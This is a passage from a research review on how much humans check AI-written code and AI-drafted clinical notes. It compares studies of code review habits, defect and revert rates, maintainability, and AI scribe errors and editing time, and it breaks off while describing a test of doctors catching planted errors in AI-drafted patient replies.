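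The rival explanation is that the agents improved. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They still favour habituation because, they argue, a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. That argument is weak because, in Lijo's model, a reviewer who correctly notices that errors have become rarer should spend less time looking for them. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so a drop in comments is consistent with both explanations.

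The better evidence for habituation is that approvals were more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. If improvements in the agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer's experience also grows over time, and the typical reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which shares two researchers with the previous study, examined the review comments. It confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how varied, technically specific or actionable the comments were. Reviewers who had stopped paying attention would probably have written vaguer comments, so this counts somewhat against habituation. It doesn't rule habituation out, because a reviewer who approves a change unread leaves no comment to analyse.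 Settling the question would require comparing the number of bugs in changes that reviewers approved early on with the number in those they approved later.

### Who counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a trend that seems to run the other way. They studied the histories of 2,860 public GitHub projects whose review process included work from both people and AI agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes merged into these projects had no human review on record. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. Over the same period, the median time to merge an agent-written change rose from about 20 minutes to two to three hours.

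This is consistent with the rise in approvals, because a project's reviewers can check more of the AI-written changes and also approve them more readily. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while *Habituation at the Gate* tracked reviewers' decisions.

A harder problem is deciding who the reviewer is. When a programmer tells an agent to make a change and then looks over the result, that programmer could count as a reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. The researchers sorted pull requests by who took part in the review, averaged over projects and over the whole period:

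| People who reviewed the change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones depends on how the person who ran the agent is classified. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent-written changes had one, compared with 48% of human-written changes. If that person counts as the author, the figure for agent-written changes drops to 25.4%, about half the rate for human-written changes.

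One way to look for dropped checks is to count how many people paid attention to each change. Someone who writes code by hand has already thought about each line, so every human-written change had at least one person's attention, and 48% had a second person's. In the records, about a third of agent-written changes had nobody's attention, 40% had one person's, and a quarter had more. By this count, AI-written code got less human checking than human-written code over the period as a whole, even though the share that nobody reviewed was falling.

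GitHub records can undercount or overcount human checking. A programmer may read an agent's code carefully before opening the pull request, which leaves no trace on GitHub. A comment from that programmer, meanwhile, may not be a check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Duma et al., 2026) found that people in these discussions were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code.

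Some of the skipped reviews look deliberate. In projects that merged changes without review, 69% of agent-written tests skipped review, but only 25% of bug fixes did. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose what to review by how risky it seems. Lijo's rule recommends this, as long as people judge the risk correctly. Tests may be a poor place to save effort, because a faulty test can hide bugs in other code.

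### Automated review as a substitute

At the company with the doubling target, AI took over much of the reviewing that people had stopped doing. Whether AI review replaced the human checks or left the code less well checked depends on how many bugs an AI reviewer finds.

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each of which contained a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers weren't told that there was a bug, and a bug counted as found if one of a reviewer's five most serious comments identified it. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6.

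The researchers selected half of the bugs from those that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and half from those that had got past whatever review the project did. The AI found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. This is a good argument for using both kinds of review, since each caught bugs that the other missed. It doesn't show which is better on its own, because the bugs were selected according to whether people had caught them.

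The AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on companies' private code. Finding bugs there more often required knowledge of the rest of the project, and the models couldn't have seen the code in training. The company that He and colleagues studied also has private code, and their data end in April 2026, three months before the best result, so its bots may well have missed more than half of the bugs in the code they reviewed. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

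AI review doesn't reliably reduce people's workload either. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, where those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. That may be because the busiest teams were the quickest to adopt it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower share than they adopted from human reviewers.

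Projects seem reluctant to rely on AI review alone. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of agent-written pull requests that only bots had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. They blame noisy bot comments. But a change that no person looked at was probably more likely to be abandoned anyway, and the data come from 2025, when AI reviewers were much weaker.

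*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for dropping mandatory human review. According to the paper, AI can now do everything review is for, and requiring a human to approve AI-written code delays the work while giving only an appearance of assurance. The silent approvals at the company lend some support to the second point. A reviewer who approves a change after a glance because 20 more are waiting gives the company little assurance, and the company would do better to admit that nobody has checked the change.

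The first point is much less convincing, because people learn about their software by reviewing it. If a bot reviews a change that another bot wrote, it may find the bugs, but when the new code fails, nobody on the team will know how it works. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people can't explain a piece, work on it and any release that depends on it would stop until they can.

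## Defects and releases after AI-written code is merged

If less thorough review lets more faults through, they should show up after the merge as bug reports, outages, repairs or reverts (undoing an earlier change). Researchers have counted all of these, and some found more faults after AI-written changes while others found fewer, even when they drew on the same collection of pull requests.

### Company records that show more failures

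The most alarming figures come from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which analysed two years of records for 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros AI sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams, and the records are its customers' task lists, code repositories and incident logs. An incident is a failure in software that people are using, such as an outage.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
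|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

Faros AI compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, which removes lasting differences between teams. But there was no comparison group, and because AI use was growing, the high-use quarters must mostly be the later ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes over those two years, such as layoffs, new customers or more careful logging of incidents. Faros AI also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so any that stayed flat are missing.

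The incident figures are inconsistent. If monthly incidents rose by 58% and each developer merged 16% more pull requests, a team of constant size should have had about 36% more incidents per pull request, rather than the reported 243%. Both incident figures could be true of the same team only if its merged pull requests fell by more than half. Faros AI doesn't explain the gap. The two figures may come from different sets of teams, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may have raised the average, since going from one incident to five counts as a 400% increase.

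The bug figures are roughly consistent, but they depend on the denominator. Pull requests became 51% larger while bugs per pull request rose 29%, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. Faros AI acknowledges that it hasn't yet adjusted for pull request size.

The rise in unreviewed merges suggests that some checks disappeared. Faros AI describes the rise both as more pull requests merged without review and as a higher rate of such merges. If it means the number, about half of the rise comes from developers merging more. Faros AI also didn't trace incidents back to the changes that caused them, so nobody can tell from these data whether unreviewed changes failed more often than reviewed ones. It blames the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, and it advises companies to track the kind of measures its product collects. The firm benefits if customers believe that AI is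 doing damage they can't see without telemetry, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

### Reverts and repairs in open-source projects

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached a much more reassuring result from public data. He studied 37,623 pull requests on GitHub from December 2024 to July 2025, of which five AI coding agents had opened 33,596 and people had opened 4,027. Projects reverted 11.5% of the merged human changes within 90 days. The rates for the agents were:

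| Agent | Reverted within 90 days | Odds relative to human changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain.

Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. Smells appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and a larger change is more likely to contain a smell. Per line of code, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

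To make the comparison fair, Kraishan used human pull requests only from the 810 projects that also had agent pull requests. He took them from the same seven months and capped the number from any one project. Those projects contained 9,750 agent pull requests, but the revert comparison includes 17,756 changes by Codex alone, so at least 8,000 came from other projects. Those other projects may revert fewer changes for reasons unrelated to Codex.

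The method for finding reverts is also rough. Kraishan looked at later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, and flagged those whose messages suggested a revert. This would count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file, and it misses faulty code that a developer rewrote without mentioning a revert.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used the same dataset but looked for repairs instead of reverts, and got the opposite result. For each merged change, they searched the next 30 days for a bug fix that touched one of the same files. Human annotators labelled a sample of these pairs by whether the fix repaired the earlier change. An AI judge, which agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, labelled the rest. Over the 30 days, 3.7% of agent changes and 2.3% of human changes needed such a repair.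 Within the 218 projects that had both kinds of change, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Codex had the fewest reverts in Kraishan's study but the highest repair rate in this one, at 5.5%. Both can be true, because developers may patch small faults and undo a change only when it is badly wrong. Where the two studies conflict, the repair study deserves more weight, because it compared changes within the same projects and checked what each fix was for. A later bug fix touched the same file after 22.9% of agent changes, but a verified repair followed only 4.5% of them. Counting every such fix as a repair would have overstated repairs about fivefold.

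Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that the agent that wrote a faulty change usually wrote the repair. People wrote 27% of the repairs to agent code, compared with 89% of the repairs to human code. Studies that count only the bugs people fix can therefore undercount bugs in agent code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) took bug fixes written by people and checked who had last changed the same file. For three AI tools, the AI had done so 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as its share of all commits would predict. This looks like evidence that AI code has fewer bugs, but the undercount could explain some of the difference.

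But the low ratios in the census are weak evidence, because they could come entirely from leaving out the repairs that AI made. If the 27% and 89% also applied to the census projects, and AI and human code were equally faulty, people would fix bugs in AI code at about 0.3 times (0.27/0.89) the rate at which they fix bugs in human code. The census ratio would then also be about 0.3 if AI wrote a small share of the commits, and higher if it wrote more. The projects and tools differ, so this explanation is only a possibility.

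Another study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), used an algorithm to trace bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain such a commit. The study presents this as a sign that agents don't add to the risk of defects.

### Complexity and the next developer

Code can work and still be hard to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file, which shows roughly when someone there began using Cursor. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects without one, using the same difference-in-differences approach as the study of the company with the doubling target.

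In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code. They made 55% more commits in the first month and 15% more in the second, but after that neither measure was significantly higher than in the comparison projects. Warnings from an automatic code scanner rose by 30% on average and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and these increases lasted.

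Most of the extra warnings seem to come from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for how fast each project was growing, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher.

Messier code does not fully explain why developers slowed down. In the study's models, higher complexity is associated with less new code in later months, but complexity would have had to more than triple to cancel out the gain from Cursor, and it rose by much less. The researchers think that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The gain in speed persisted in months when people were still editing their Cursor settings. The loss of the early gain is therefore not good evidence that skipped checks later slowed developers down. Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, and many probably had little code review to begin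 with. The tools date from 2024 and early 2025.

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents and found that the fixes had introduced new problems. Most were signs of poor structure, and the scanner rated many as major or critical. They conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. Scanner warnings include false alarms, though, and the complexity score can't show whether a person would struggle with the code.

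*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other developers to maintain. In late 2024, 76 developers added a feature to a small web application, about half of them with AI. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to 75 other developers, who had to extend them without AI. They found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between developers who inherited AI-assisted code and those who inherited code written without AI.

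The AI users in the first phase took 30.7% less time at the median. The researchers assigned AI to people who already preferred working with it, so that comparison wasn't randomized. The second phase was randomized, so differences between the developers who inherited the code could affect its result only by chance.

The experiment could have missed a modest penalty. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and the completion times leave out anyone who gave up because the code was confusing. All the inherited code had passed acceptance tests, so the result applies to code that had been through at least one real check. It also covers a single small extension rather than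 years of accumulated changes.

### Why releases grew less than code

If developers can write far more code and nobody has to check it, they should be able to publish far more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at each stage from writing code to releasing it. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

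They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together, these raised output at each stage as follows:

| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The 180% rise in commits is the sum of three separate estimates: 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents working alongside the developer, and 34% for agents working alone. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the full 180% rise.

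Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while people put in the same effort, their estimates imply that output at the next stage grows by

(0.75 · A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts 1.55 times as many files, close to the observed 1.51. Applying it again at each later stage gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with 1.10 observed. If the people who turn code into finished software have no more time than before, the formula limits growth at each stage to 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59 times, however much the previous stage grows.

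This fits with people still reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. If they had dropped those stages altogether, releases could have grown almost as fast as code. Faros AI found something similar in the tenth of its data that covers deployments, where teams deployed 11% less often while merging more code.

However, the release figures don't prove that people kept checking the code. The model assumes that an agent's output has no value until a person reviews it, so it can't represent a dropped check. AI also tends to write longer code, which inflates line counts. And a project that releases a new version every month may keep that schedule while putting three times as many changes in each release, so a team could skip much of its review without releasing more often.

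There is also little sign that people use the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total ratings for each month's new apps stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people just haven't found them, and they have no direct measure of software quality.

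### Why the defect measures disagree

These studies count different things, over different periods, and each measure has its own blind spot.

| Measure | Period | Result with AI | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs and incidents (Faros AI) | Quarters, over two years | More | Other changes over the same period |
| Reverts (Kraishan) | 90 days | Half to 1.3 times the human odds | Faults nobody noticed or that someone quietly rewrote |
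| Verified repairs (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 30 days | 1.6 times the human odds | Faults that surface later |
| Bugs that people fixed (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*) | Project history | Fewer than expected | Bugs that AI fixed |
| Warnings and complexity (He and colleagues) | Months after adoption | More | Whether the code ever causes trouble |
| Next developer's time and code quality (Borg and colleagues) | One task | No significant difference | Small effects and slow build-up |

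A developer can revert or repair a change only after someone has noticed the fault. If a team stops looking closely at its code, it will find fewer faults, and its revert rate may fall while the code gets worse. A low revert rate is therefore much more reassuring in a project where people test and inspect the code after the merge. Likewise, the flat reverts at the company with the doubling target are much more reassuring if people there test and inspect merged code. Incidents depend less on the team's attention, because customers complain when a service stops working, but many faults never cause an incident. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, so a 30-day or 90-day count can miss it.

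The studies also cover different code. AI agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros AI's data, where developers mostly used AI and then submitted the work themselves. Kraishan studied only pull requests that agents had opened, as did Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Developers may give agents the simpler tasks, which would make the agents look better, and a private company's systems may fail in ways that an open-source library can't.

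Measures also differ in whether they count faults per change or in total. The rate per change is more useful for deciding whether a particular change was worth writing with AI, while the total is more useful for deciding how many people the team needs to answer customer complaints.

### What an incident would have to cost

A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that one change in 200 caused an incident before the company adopted AI, and that AI now saves an hour of work per change. If incidents per change rise by 243%, as in Faros AI's headline figure, there are 0.005 × 2.43, or about 0.012, extra incidents per change. The break-even error cost, λ*, is then

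60 minutes / 0.01215 ≈ 4,940 minutes

or about 82 hours per incident. If an incident costs less than that in everyone's time, AI saves time overall.

Now suppose that each incident takes the company's engineers 30 hours to fix, and that 400 customers lose 15 minutes each, or 100 hours in total. Per change, the company saves an hour and spends about 22 minutes on extra incidents, so its timesheets would show a net gain of 38 minutes. But customers lose 73 minutes per change, which leaves the company and its customers together 35 minutes worse off.

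With the 36% increase that Faros AI's other figures imply, the break-even time rises to about 556 hours. The same incidents would then take engineers and customers a combined 14 minutes per change, and AI would save 46 minutes overall.

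## Clinical notes and patient messages drafted by AI

Signing a clinical note is roughly like merging code. An AI scribe records a patient's visit and drafts the note, and the clinician who signs it takes responsibility for its contents. Other clinicians later rely on the note to treat the patient, so the signer may not face the consequences of a mistake they missed.

### From a recorded visit to a signed note

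*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes the usual steps in drafting a clinical note with AI. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech recognition software transcribes it and labels the speakers. A language model then selects what seems clinically relevant and arranges it as a note, sometimes using the patient's existing record. The draft for a 15-minute visit takes about a minute. The clinician reads, corrects and approves the draft, and the note goes into the record.

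Errors can enter at either of the first two steps. One speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Such systems also lose short sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's entire answer to a question. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) cites a study in which Google's and Amazon's systems got these sounds wrong more than 90% of the time. The language model can also draw a false conclusion from a correct transcript. Rebecca Andrews, a physician interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, said the scribe recorded a patient as a vegetarian after the patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein.

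Andrews could catch that mistake because the word was on the page and she knew it was wrong. To catch an omission, a clinician has to recall the visit and notice what is missing from the note, which is much of the work of writing it from scratch.

The studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed suggest that 1.47% of the sentences AI scribes write contain invented information, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript contain relevant information the scribes leave out. About 44% of the inventions were serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions. In direct comparisons, AI scribes omitted less than clinicians did but invented more.

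### Time saved in the trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or write notes as usual for two months. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds. The trial's estimate of Nabla's saving was 9.5% of note time, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX Copilot users saved 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

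Physicians in the Nabla group used the tool in only 29.5% of their visits. If the average time saving covers all their notes and came entirely from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds per use. Physicians may have chosen the visits where it helped most, so using it in every visit might save less time per note.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin trial in which 66 clinicians received an Abridge scribe in three waves, in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the time saved as 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. Without the most extreme 0.5% of observations, it was about 20 minutes. The university's health system, UW Health, rounded the saving up to 30 minutes in *New research shows ambient AI measurably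 improves health care practitioner well-being*.

A much larger study without random assignment found a similar effect. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, researchers at five US institutions compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with almost 6,800 who didn't. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They may have spent slightly more time on other tasks there, though the difference could be due to chance.

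Clinicians tend to report larger savings than the software records. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants in the pilot said they saved hours a week outside clinic time. The two groups were not identical, but clinicians may also have mistaken easier work for faster work, as the developers in METR's study seem to have done.

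Making the work easier is valuable in itself. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. One of the five-institution study's authors said in a Mass General Brigham statement that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout.

The measured gain also depends on what the AI scribe is compared with. By the time Afshar and Baumann presented their results, the number of clinicians at Wisconsin who used remote human scribes had fallen from 250 to 35. A human scribe is a second person who heard the visit, so the doctor may have less to do afterwards. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists a study in which notes took 4.3 minutes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one.

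### What the trials checked besides time

Physicians surveyed in the UCLA trial said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns. Neither the trial's abstract nor UCLA's announcement mentions an audit of the signed notes. The survey results exclude errors that physicians didn't notice and therefore left in the record.

The Wisconsin team scored 7,966 notes for quality, and they averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The team's slides list an AI model as the judge and include no scores for notes written without AI, so these figures can't show whether the scribe made the notes better or worse.

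Professional coders also inspected 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, to see whether the billing diagnosis matched the documentation. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10 and the others 5.94. People did check these notes, but only for whether the diagnosis matched the documentation, so the audit would miss a diagnosis that the scribe invented and the clinician billed for.

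Even a narrow audit can reveal problems that time measurements can't. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025), about the same project, reports that billing-code accuracy dropped from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template. Clinicians could have kept saving 20 minutes a day without anyone noticing the drop.

### How long clinicians spend on a draft

In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) compared the same clinicians with and without an AI scribe in the 14 emergency departments of a Virginia hospital network. Clinicians chose for each note whether to use AI. They typed 722 fewer characters per note with it, but their editing time was practically the same. The median difference was 0.17 minutes longer with AI, with an interval from one minute shorter to about a minute and a half longer.

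The scribe may still have saved time. The researchers started timing at the first keystroke or click after a draft existed, so for conventional notes they left out the writing of the first draft, which is the part a scribe replaces. Their result suggests that clinicians spend about as long revising an AI draft as revising their own.

That would count against the idea that clinicians skip checks, but the researchers also excluded notes with text but no editing time. The comparison therefore leaves out drafts that clinicians signed without editing, as well as the time careful clinicians spent reading before their first click. The scribe clearly helped to reduce copying from earlier notes, which is a common way for old mistakes to survive in a record. Copied text appeared in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes, compared with 18.3% of the others.

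A small study of a hand surgeon comes closer to measuring the time saved at equal quality. Doss, Aryee and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, recorded 68 visits and had GPT-3.5 draft the notes. The surgeon averaged 81.2 seconds to write a note and 55.1 seconds to edit a draft until it was as complete and accurate as their usual notes. Six of the drafts contained critical errors, and the editing time includes fixing them.

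The saving of 26 seconds, about a third, could be too high or too low. The surgeon wrote a note right after each visit and edited the AI's version later that day. Having already written the note probably made it easier to see what the draft lacked, though the delay may have made the visit harder to remember. The surgeon also spoke examination findings aloud for the recording, which moved some of the documentation into the visit. The 55 seconds exclude that time and the time to upload the recording and produce the draft. The surgeon alone judged when a draft was good enough.

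Other clinicians take longer to edit drafts. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which editing averaged 4.5 minutes per draft, about as long as the UCLA physicians spent on a whole note before they had a scribe.

### Drafts that nobody edited

The largest set of editing records comes from Capio, a healthcare provider in Sweden. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) started with 376,596 drafts and excluded 138,196 with no recorded edits and 2,247 that seemed to have been open for more than three hours. Clinicians spent a median of 93 seconds editing the remaining 236,153.

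The excluded drafts matter more here than the remaining ones. They make up 36.7% of the scribe's drafts, although the paper reports about 42%. Follow-up conversations with users suggested three explanations: some clinicians accepted the draft as it was, some moved it into the medical record and edited it there, and some abandoned it and wrote their own note.

If clinicians accepted all the unedited drafts, more than a third of drafts went into patients' records unchanged, but if they abandoned them all, none did, and the scribe was less useful than it looked. The unedited drafts may also include a fourth group, those with a single recorded change, because the researchers measured editing time from the first change to the last.

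An unedited draft may still have been read, since a clinician can read a short, accurate note closely and find nothing to fix. The Swedish software makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can transfer a note, but it can't make them read the note during that time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that the note at Stanford has a section stating that the clinician reviewed the draft. Like a silent approval in code review, the statement doesn't show how closely anyone looked.

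Capio's managers can see which notes clinicians transferred to the record. The researchers didn't extract that information, but they say it could still be recovered. Linking it to the editing data would at least separate the abandoned drafts from the rest. Some of the researchers work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe, though someone without ties to the company did the statistics.

If clinicians gradually stopped checking, editing time should fall as they gained experience. At Capio, the median was 84.0 seconds in the first two months and 84.5 afterwards, and the share of unedited drafts hardly changed. Providence, a US health system, may have seen a different pattern. AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI* reports that after-hours documentation there declined over time, and that the researchers think clinicians at first reviewed notes in the evening and later spent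 less time doing so. The clinicians may have become complacent or learned which parts of a draft needed attention.

In the October 2026 survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they checked about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted AI more checked less completely, and those who had seen it make errors checked more. Most users had seen clinically relevant errors. As the paper acknowledges, the survey can't distinguish sensible selective checking from carelessness. Clinicians may also overstate how much they check.

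### How many errors review removes

O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes were made with speech recognition, where software types out what a person says, so the figures are not direct evidence about AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying such evidence to every modern scribe.

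Reviewing dictation is easier than reviewing a note drafted by an AI scribe. The doctor has already decided what belongs in a dictated note, so a mistake usually shows up as a strange word or a wrong number in a sentence the doctor remembers saying. An AI scribe selects the content and generates the wording, and its sentences read smoothly even when they are false. Review therefore probably removes a smaller share of a scribe's errors than of dictation errors. Even with dictation, about one in 13 signed notes had a significant error.

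*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 junior doctors at a German eye clinic, whose discharge letters all went to a senior doctor for approval. Eleven chose to use an AI tool that suggested the next sentence or two as they typed. Their writing speed rose from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, while the others' rose from 41.8 to 44.4.

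The senior doctors didn't send letters back more often. Average rounds of review per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 for AI users and from 1.27 to 1.23 for the other doctors. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. So there is no sign that the junior doctors saved time by leaving more work for their seniors. However, the researchers didn't record how long the seniors spent on each letter or what they missed, and the doctors chose whether to use AI.

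### Blinded ratings of the notes

A study from Danish general practice suggests that notes can get better while doctors spend less time on them. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* (Olsen, Harbig and colleagues, 2026) compared 239 notes from 20 doctors before they got an AI scribe with 236 from afterwards. Two outside physicians rated the final notes without knowing which were written with the scribe. On a five-point scale, average quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53, structure from 4.30 to 4.60 and clarity from 4.42 to 4.73. The doctors also reported spending less time per note.

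The raters disagreed, though. One rater's average quality score rose from 4.00 to 4.63, while the other's fell from 4.58 to 4.44. The doctors could also leave out consultations they considered unsuitable, and the study had no comparison group.

The most important limitation for detecting errors is that the raters saw only the notes. They could judge whether a note was clear and coherent, but without a recording or patient record they couldn't tell whether a symptom was missing or a dose was wrong. The grades in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment had the same limitation. The note ratings are good evidence that the doctors didn't hand over sloppier notes, but weak evidence about whether the notes were accurate.

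Studies that rate drafts before a doctor corrects them give mixed results. TechTarget describes a test of 11 AI scribes on staged primary care visits, some with background noise or face masks. Blinded raters scored the AI scribes' notes lower than notes that clinicians wrote from the same recordings. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes from 18 real appointments scored 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5 versus 4.83).

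The studies differ in who judged the notes and at what stage:

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Comparison with unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | The physicians who used the scribe | Errors they had noticed | No |
| Wisconsin trial, quality scores | An AI model | Notes written with the scribe | No |
| Wisconsin trial, billing codes | Professional coders | Match between note and billing diagnosis | Yes |
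| Danish general practice | Two blinded physicians | Signed notes, without a recording or record | Yes |
| German eye clinic | Senior doctors | Letters submitted for approval | Yes |
| Test of 11 scribes | Blinded raters | Drafts that no doctor had corrected | Yes |

None of these studies checked signed notes against recordings of the visits, with and without a scribe, as an audit for escaped errors would.

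### Replies to patients with planted errors

Patients also write to their doctors through online portals, and many record systems now draft the replies. A doctor usually edits such a draft without having just spoken to the patient, and so may remember less to check it against.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

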